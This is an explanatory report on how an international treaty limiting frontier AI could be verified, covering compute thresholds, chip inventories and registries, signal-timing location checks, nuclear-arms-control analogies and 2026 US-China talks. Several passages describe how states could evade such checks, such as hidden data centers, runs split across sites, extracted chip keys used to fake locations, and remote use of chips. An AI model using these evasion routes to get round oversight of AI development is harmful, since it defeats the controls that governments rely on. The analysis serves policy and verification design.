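# Verifying an international AI treaty that covers chips, data, data centers, know-how and models

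## What an AI treaty would regulate and what it means to verify it

An international AI treaty would limit how states and the companies on their territory build or use the most capable AI models. Policy papers call these models frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* applies the term to general-purpose models that can match or exceed today's most advanced models at many tasks.

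Proposals for a treaty range from a duty to report large projects, to a cap on the computing power used for one model, to a complete halt. Under any of these, a state that complies takes on a burden whether or not its rival does, and a rival that cheats could gain a lead in a technology with military uses. Governments will therefore want to know how they would detect a breach before they sign. As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force provides for verification of frontier AI.

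### From chip to working model

A broad treaty would cover chips, data centers, data, know-how and models. These are the ingredients and the product of a single process.

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of comparison. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A data center houses the chips, often many thousands, and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let many of them work on one job.

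Developers create a model by training it. A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers. The chips feed it a piece of data, such as text with the next word hidden, compare its prediction with the right answer, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the developer has the model attempt tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and adjusts the numbers to favor the attempts that succeeded. The final numbers are called the weights. The file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it.

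Know-how is the algorithms, research results and practical skill that developers use at every stage of building a model. They use it to decide which design to train, which data to use and in what proportions, and how to keep a training run going when some of its chips fail. Better know-how produces a more capable model from the same chips, so a treaty that counts only chips would miss that improvement.

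Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, whether to answer a customer's question or to have an AI agent write software for hours. The same chips can do both training and inference. The line between the two has also become less clear, because developers use one model's outputs to train the next and let models carry out part of the research.

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that rate. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would then perform

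10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Five thousand chips would reach the same total in 200 days. A treaty could tie a rule to a total of this kind or to a number of chips, and either figure would be a compute threshold. An inspector can count the chips in a building, although they may serve any purpose. A FLOP total measures how much computation the chips did over months, which an inspector can't determine by looking at the building.

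Chips and data centers are physical, while data, know-how and model weights are information that people can copy and send. Largely for this reason, the Scientific Advisory Board regards computing power ("compute") as one of the most promising targets for verification. Frontier development needs a great deal of it, outsiders can detect and measure it, and suppliers can withhold it. The Board adds that suppliers' ability to withhold compute makes it contested, since some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others.

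### What an inspector does

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement does what it promised. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they find a breach. The Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" more loosely, to mean one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, which also covers a company's claim to have run a certain safety test. The narrower sense suits a treaty better because it ties every check to a written obligation. For example, measuring inference is verification only if the parties promised to limit inference, and is otherwise intelligence gathering.

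The inspector is the party or body that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the state being checked. Verification normally starts from a declaration, which is the state's report on its own chips, sites, training runs or models. Suppose a state declares twelve data centers with 400,000 chips in total. The inspector can test whether the declaration is correct by visiting the twelve sites and comparing the chips with the list. Even if every chip matches, the declaration may not be complete, because the state could have a thirteenth site. Anything the state left out is "undeclared", and much of the difficulty in verifying an AI treaty comes from undeclared items.

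A second source of information makes a false declaration riskier. The Board describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. To hide a run, a developer would then need the chip owner's help or chips of its own. The Board also lists whistleblower protection as a verification method, since employees often know things that no instrument would detect.

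National technical means are the methods a state can use to observe another without its permission, such as taking satellite images and intercepting signals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in a 2026 report that US intelligence agencies develop such methods to monitor AI computing. These methods suit the search for undeclared sites, but they are much weaker at showing what the chips inside a building compute. For that, an inspector needs to enter the building or have equipment inside that the inspector can trust.

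Letting inspectors into a data center could expose secrets. A frontier data center holds model weights worth billions of dollars and the data of uninvolved customers, and it may do work for the armed forces. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Inspectors might count the racks of chips and read the power meters but see no customer's files. The Board notes that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, so some states will object even to declaring them.

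Nearly every object on the list is also dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and prohibited uses, so possession alone doesn't prove a violation. For example, a hospital network or a video service could legitimately own 50,000 chips that an inspector finds in a warehouse.

The Board thinks parties can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and inference, where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed a declared safety procedure. It does not think anyone can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for an outside party. The most ambitious proposal is to build the checks into the hardware, so that rivals need not agree on a human auditor whom both trust. The Board reports that expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

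### Two kinds of verification

Writers on AI treaties draw heavily on the example of nuclear weapons and often blend two practices with different purposes. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) with James McKeon, separates them.

The first is the safeguards work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. Its inspectors examine lawful activities inside a state, such as generating electricity, and try to establish that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They aim to detect in good time the loss of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A state breaches its obligations if it refuses safeguards or inspectors catch it violating them.

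The second practice is arms control, in which two or more states, often enemies, agree to limit their own weapons or tests, and each checks whether what it observes of the other is consistent with those limits. Panda and McKeon stress that this kind of verification has no general form. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, each side sent inspectors into the other's facilities. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies instead on a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions from a distance. The network operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

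For AI, safeguards would check whether a data center that a company declares as a commercial inference site is secretly training a prohibited model. Arms control verification would check whether China or the United States has more chips or larger training runs than it agreed to. Panda and McKeon observe that AI writers usually apply the safeguards model to uses of computing power within a state. A serious US-China treaty would probably need both approaches. Its limits would bind two rivals, as in arms control, but most of the regulated objects would be in private companies' commercial buildings, where the daily work of verification would resemble safeguards.

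Most states under IAEA safeguards have renounced nuclear weapons and let the agency confirm it. Neither the United States nor China has renounced frontier AI, and each would both sponsor inspections and be subject to them. The IAEA's successes are therefore weak evidence that either country would open its leading laboratories to the other. The INF Treaty is a more encouraging precedent on that point, but its inspectors looked for missiles, which, unlike AI chips and models, have no civilian customers.

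Panda and McKeon also believe that domestic and international politics hindered nuclear verification more than technical limits did, and they expect the same for AI.

### Where diplomacy stands

Demand for some form of agreement grew in 2026, including inside the AI industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, the letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address them. IFP found empirical support for the first claim but only qualitative arguments for the other two, and criticized the letter for not justifying any of them in detail. Dario Amodei,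 the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also published a pacing proposal, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focuses on extinction risk from AI, have drafted a full treaty.

The letter calls for tools because few exist. IFP's own recommendations include hardware testbeds, building one fully verifiable data center, and a consortium of government and industry to prototype verification technology. IFP also recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. All of this is advice to the US government, not something the two countries have agreed to.

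There is less on the official record. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said that a first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

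During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments committed to holding a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to opening a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had adopted the term, while Chinese statements kept to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Even if the governments settled both points, the channel would carry only what a government chose to report. It gives neither side a right to check anything, so it is not verification in either of the two senses.

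Within days, both governments also stated their positions on the next step. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). An international inspectorate modeled on the IAEA would conflict with the American position. A bilateral arrangement in the arms control tradition would at least avoid that objection.

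It is uncertain whether the United States and China held the separate AI session due in November, since no readout of one appears to be public as of December 5. On November 17 the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the American agenda to include checks on advanced systems before their release, an item missing from China's public summary. On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement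 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese entities, AsiaOne reported. This complicates any request for declarations, because a treaty inspector would need a full Chinese list of chips and sites, and American officials could use the same list to find gaps in their export controls.

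## Why many dual-use objects are harder to verify than one

Every modern arms control agreement limits something that also has civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain why governments sign some agreements and give up on others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties of the technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military form from its civilian form, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Agreements are hardest to reach when the two forms look alike and the technology is used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to be true of AI.

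An AI treaty would be harder still to verify because it would have to cover several dual-use objects at once, and a state that is short of one can partly make up for it with more of another. Their theory doesn't address this difficulty.

### What makes a technology hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling military from civilian activity "distinguishability". It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of an object look alike, whether they are built and deployed in the same way, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, and shipyards build the two differently. An enrichment plant looks much the same whether it enriches uranium for reactors or for bombs. Inspectors need more access when it is harder to tell the two uses apart from outside.

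"Integration" here means how many military and civilian tasks depend on a technology. It determines what else an inspector learns during a visit. An inspector at a nuclear power plant finds out little about a country's tanks or ships. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no risk to anything outside the civil nuclear program. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones, however, could learn how the country would produce other military drones in wartime, as well as commercial secrets.

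Together the two properties give four combinations, each with a typical outcome:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that states check from outside or through restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, anti-satellite weapons: proposals or talks, but no agreement |

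Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Inspectors there need a great deal of access, and states have the most to lose by granting it.

To test the theory, they examined 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They rated the outcome as strongly supporting the theory in 23 cases, moderately supporting it in one, and neutral in five. The moderate case is biological weapons since 1953, where states reached an agreement but included no means of verifying it. The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same two people devised the categories and sorted the technologies into them. Also, only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which governments may never have wanted to limit.

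The histories of two technologies are more persuasive, because the same two governments negotiated throughout. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellite cameras helped, but a 1971 US intelligence estimate attributed the clearer picture to the physical differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

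Space weapons became harder to recognize as space technology developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions, because American officials were confident that they could recognize an orbiting weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and shipping companies relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". Hostility between the two governments can't by itself explain why the talks failed, because they signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979, as the first round was stalling.

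### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The features that make an AI system military are probably in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse because the same algorithms might reveal something about many other weapons and products. They therefore suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI, where others can observe the effects, instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that the other side would then learn of a violation only after the damage.

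That forecast is about military applications, but a treaty on frontier AI could restrict something other than military use. If the treaty banned every training run above a certain size, an inspector wouldn't need to know whether a model was for an army or a bank. The inspector would need to distinguish a very large training run from the chips' other work. That is also difficult, but a very large run leaves physical traces, unlike a program's purpose.

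Vaynman and Volpe's data offer little direct guidance on chips. They excluded anything that can be a component of a weapon but not a weapon itself, and give the microprocessor as an example. They say that most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. But they also say that states had little to gain from such limits, so the absence of agreements doesn't show that verification was the obstacle.

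Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same theory to the computing power behind frontier models and finds that it "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a computing cluster may likewise serve researchers, paying customers and an intelligence agency. But a cluster for frontier training is a large industrial installation, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. On this view, computing power is close to the dead zone but has physical features that most technologies there lack.

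### The five objects compared with enriched uranium

Nuclear safeguards can concentrate on one kind of material. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors who can account for the material don't need to control knowledge of physics.

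None of the five objects of an AI treaty has all of these advantages:

| Object | Can an inspector count it? | Can someone copy it? | How large is it? | Lawful uses | Narrow point of supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weight and enrichment | No | Tens of kilograms for a bomb | Few, mainly reactor fuel | Yes, enrichment plants |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | No | Hand-sized, but frontier training takes thousands | Very many | Yes, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced |
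| Data centers | Yes, once found | No | Large buildings with heavy power use | Very many | Partly, through chips and power equipment |
| Training data | Poorly, since copies are identical | Yes | Ten trillion words fit on a few hard drives | Very many | No, much of it is on the open internet |
| Know-how | No | Yes, through papers, conversations and job changes | No physical size | Very many | Weak, since staff leave the few leading companies |
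| Model weights | Poorly, since copies are identical | Yes | A trillion numbers at two bytes each take 2 terabytes, one portable drive | Very many | Only until a copy leaves the developer |

Chips and data centers resemble uranium in most respects. If 500 chips are missing from a warehouse, an inspector can notice the shortfall and investigate. But if someone copies a file of weights, the original is still there and nothing is missing. The kind of accounting that the IAEA does for nuclear material therefore doesn't work for data, know-how or weights. Chips and data centers do differ from uranium in their lawful uses. Uranium has few, which is much of the reason states could tolerate inspections, while AI chips have as many as computing itself.

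How the objects combine matters just as much. A developer who lacks chips can partly compensate with better algorithms or with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, whereas a bomb maker can't replace fissile material with clever design. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms could let a run below the treaty's threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. If better methods halved the computation needed to train a given model every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 chips in three years to finish in the same time. Reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer, can also gain new abilities without a new training run.

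Even a state that has copied another's data and learned all of its methods can't train a frontier model without a large number of chips, and most proposals rely on this. As long as that holds, inspectors can rely mainly on tracking chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, and can tolerate some ignorance about the rest. The exception is a finished model, because a state that steals the weights doesn't need to train anything, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it.

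### Four things an inspector would have to establish

The most detailed plan built on computing power is a working paper from the research institute RAND, with the same Mauricio Baker as lead author. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into four subgoals, two for declared uses of chips and two for undeclared ones:

- **1A, truthful reports:** The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
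- **1B, compliance:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the treaty requires, such as a passing result on a safety test.
- **2A, known data centers:** The declared work accounts for everything that the chips in known data centers did.
- **2B, hidden chips:** Nobody has a secret data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation.

A known data center with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak rate can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Its operator might declare one training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and say that answering customers' requests took another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For 1A, the inspector must find out whether the declared run really produced the declared model, and whether the computation attributed to customers was really done for them. For 1B, the inspector checks the run against the treaty's threshold and the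 model against any required tests.

The declared work adds up to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained. That is nearly enough to repeat the training run in secret, so the site currently fails 2A. But the operator may be innocent, because the declared work would account for everything if the chips averaged 30% of their peak rate over the year instead of 40%. The inspector needs an independent measurement of that average. Even if everything at this site were accounted for, that wouldn't help with 2B, which concerns unlisted buildings.

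Baker and colleagues note that verification involves much the same work whatever the treaty's rules are: identifying which models, data and code the chips used, and then testing them. Computing power therefore also matters for verifying other items in the table. Data and weights are nearly impossible to track as they move around the world, but they have no effect until chips process them, and an inspector has a chance to see them at that point.

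Electricity is a poor quantity to limit, though it would be simpler to meter. An inspector can't tell from a data center's power bill whether it was training models or streaming video, and newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour, so a fixed cap on power would allow more computation every year. Baker and colleagues use power readings to help estimate how much the chips computed. For algorithms, an inspector would have no total against which to check a declaration. Computing power has the further advantage that, as Daley observes, a large training run can generate evidence before the model is complete.

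The plan covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues set this limit so that inspectors could oversee frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller projects. The limit leaves out a small team that modifies an existing model, or a government that runs a stolen one for a few hundred analysts. The plan also depends on frontier training continuing to need thousands of chips. In the example where the number of chips needed halves every year, a developer that needs 10,000 chips today would drop below a limit of 2,000 in the third year.

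Within that scope, Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance, with two caveats. The methods that rely on chips and sensors will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, although whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start much sooner. A rule that inspectors can verify may also be the wrong rule, since proof that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't show that the resulting model is safe.

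### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Baker's 2023 study gives that idea some support. He examined the strongest verification system of each of three kinds: IAEA inspections with expanded access, the US-Soviet and US-Russian missile inspections, and the worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests. None has had a known major failure, and together they detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were at most a few such attempts, and the record wouldn't include violations that nobody discovered.

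Inspectors under the IAEA's earlier, weaker system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. An AI inspectorate that started with declared data centers, as most proposals do, would at first leave undeclared ones unchecked.

Baker thinks preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems of an AI treaty to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. Companies and armed forces may not want to disclose where their data centers are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards.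 Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

These conclusions depend on work that had not been done when Baker wrote. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could tighten quickly. Baker considered only industrial-scale training on specialized chips with built-in verification mechanisms, so his reassuring conclusions apply to chips and data centers but not to data, know-how or leaked weights.

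Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology often start from AI's wide range of uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology to share its policies. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, found a "category error" in the AI plans that the United States and China released in July 2025. It argued that both governments treated AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, when the real contest is between industrial bases over inputs. This is a good argument against treating models like warheads, but a weaker one against counting chips, which are among the inputs NIPP has in mind.

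Daley raises a problem that better counting wouldn't solve. Some nuclear treaties rested on parity: each side could destroy the other, and neither expected that to change. A government that is ahead in AI and believes its lead could become a lasting monopoly has no comparable reason to accept limits. Daley therefore borrows methods from arms control but doesn't assume the same bargain is available. He thinks a duty to give advance notice of large training runs is more plausible than a cap, but only if neither side expects a small lead to last.

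Specialists in nuclear policy joined the debate in September 2026. Gibbons (2026) warned in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and Panda and Christopher LaRoche published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with the analogy. In a podcast episode the next month, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon still regard verification as one area where the analogy offers useful guidance.

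Much of that guidance is political. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections.

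Starting at home, as LaRoche and Panda urge, would also help verification, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are computing can't make a reliable declaration to others, even if it wants to comply. In the agreement Daley sketches, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare those records with chip inventories.

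## Counting the chips

Daley's sketch depends on comparing computing records with an inventory of chips. No inventory is exact, so the parties would need to know how large an error they can tolerate. That depends on how few chips someone would need to violate the treaty.

### How many chips a violation takes

An H100 running at 40% of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does, in 90 days (7.776 million seconds),

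0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If a treaty banned training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a violator would need about 32,000 H100s to finish one in 90 days, but only about 8,000 to finish in a year. Better methods will also reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model.

The world has far more chips than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, studied chip smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026) and put 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025. That implies a stock of about 22 million, or between 19 and 26 million if the 3% is rounded. The stock has grown since.

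One percent of 22 million chips is 220,000, enough for six forbidden 90-day runs at once and nearly a seventh, or about 27 runs in a year. To rule out even one 90-day run by counting alone, inspectors would need an inventory accurate to about 0.15%. Under this rule, 32,000 H100-equivalents would serve the same purpose as 8 kilograms of plutonium does in nuclear safeguards.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because a 1% error could be the sum of thousands of small discrepancies at different owners, and scattered chips are harder to use for one job. But distance is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may be able to split one large run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

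### Establishing the existing stock

In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors locate all AI chips at one point in time and then monitor them. States would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would require access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips.

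The first list is the weak point, because cameras at the declared sites will not show chips that a state left off it. Inspectors can look for missing chips by comparing the list with the sales records of chip designers and server makers.

A comparison of this kind has already exposed a large gap. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly recent models, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, or enough for three of the 90-day runs. The gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI says that possibly none of them reached China. A treaty inspector would often face the same uncertainty, since chips can also be in transit, in storage or at a site that someone forgot to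 report.

### Watching the factories and keeping a registry

New chips are easier to count than old ones because they come from few places. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists factory inspections among ten verification methods. Inspectors would check how many chips a plant makes and whether the chips follow any rules on hardware design.

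Inspectors would have to count finished chips, not just the silicon wafers the factory cuts them from. Some chips on every wafer are defective, and the factory knows the proportion better than inspectors do. If a factory reports that 70% of its chips work when the true figure is 75%, one working chip in fifteen is missing from the records. Inspectors could catch this underreporting by watching the later stages, where workers test each chip and package it with its memory.

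Even a perfect count of chips would not show who gets them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts how Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but that did not help identify the real customer.

The parties need a registry with an entry for each chip, recording its identifier, owner, intended location, and every later sale or move. No such registry covers the world's AI chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed something close to one for American exports. Sellers would have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever they exported or re-exported a controlled chip or transferred its ownership.

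Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A registry fails if one of them sells the chip without reporting the sale, or reports a shell company as the buyer. States may also object to disclosing that much information.

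Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which a few manufacturers control the chip supply is ending. On-chip mechanisms for measuring computation could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, inspectors might have more factories to watch, in countries less willing to admit them.

### Confirming where a chip is

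Location verification checks whether a chip is at its registered location. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

It works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and starts a clock.
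2. The chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, which proves that the answer came from that chip.
3. The landmark stops the clock and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark server sends a chip a message and gets the answer after *t* milliseconds, the signal has traveled both ways, so the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 750 kilometers of Singapore, a circle that includes Kuala Lumpur and excludes mainland China. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

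The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the answer travel faster than light. So a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found the method much harder to fake than GPS but much less precise. According to research described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

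The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

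Even so, CSET's endorsement is cautious, because it finds serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It concludes that the US government could deploy the system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. The firmware update might cost less than a million dollars, according to research that Transformer cites, but a full system also needs landmarks, someone to run them, and inspectors to follow up on suspicious responses.

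Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay makes the location less certain. Twenty-mile accuracy is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, which is what American export officials want to know. But if an operator in China moved 10,000 chips from a declared data center to an undeclared one ten miles away, the timed signals might look the same to a treaty inspector. The servers that time the signals must also be close to the chip to locate it precisely, so the United States would need servers it trusts on Chinese soil, and China would need the same in the United States.

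The method also depends on keeping the private key secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts it from a chip can fake the chip's location. Extracting it may be too hard for an ordinary smuggler, but treaty verification also has to work against governments. Ansari thinks that making chips tamper-proof against a state may be unrealistic, and that it would be enough if tampering left evidence an inspector could find later, as in nuclear safeguards.

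Chips that are switched off don't respond, so the method reveals little about them during shipping and storage, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that stockpile could do 18 of the 90-day runs. A treaty would need a rule for chips that don't respond, for example that the owner must show them to an inspector within a certain number of days.

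A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so a chip could pass a location check while someone in another country uses it remotely. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

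### What companies and US law require

A limited form of tracking is already in use. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its free tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. If they were all B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, they would be around 1% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two most recent generations of chips, which do not include the H100.

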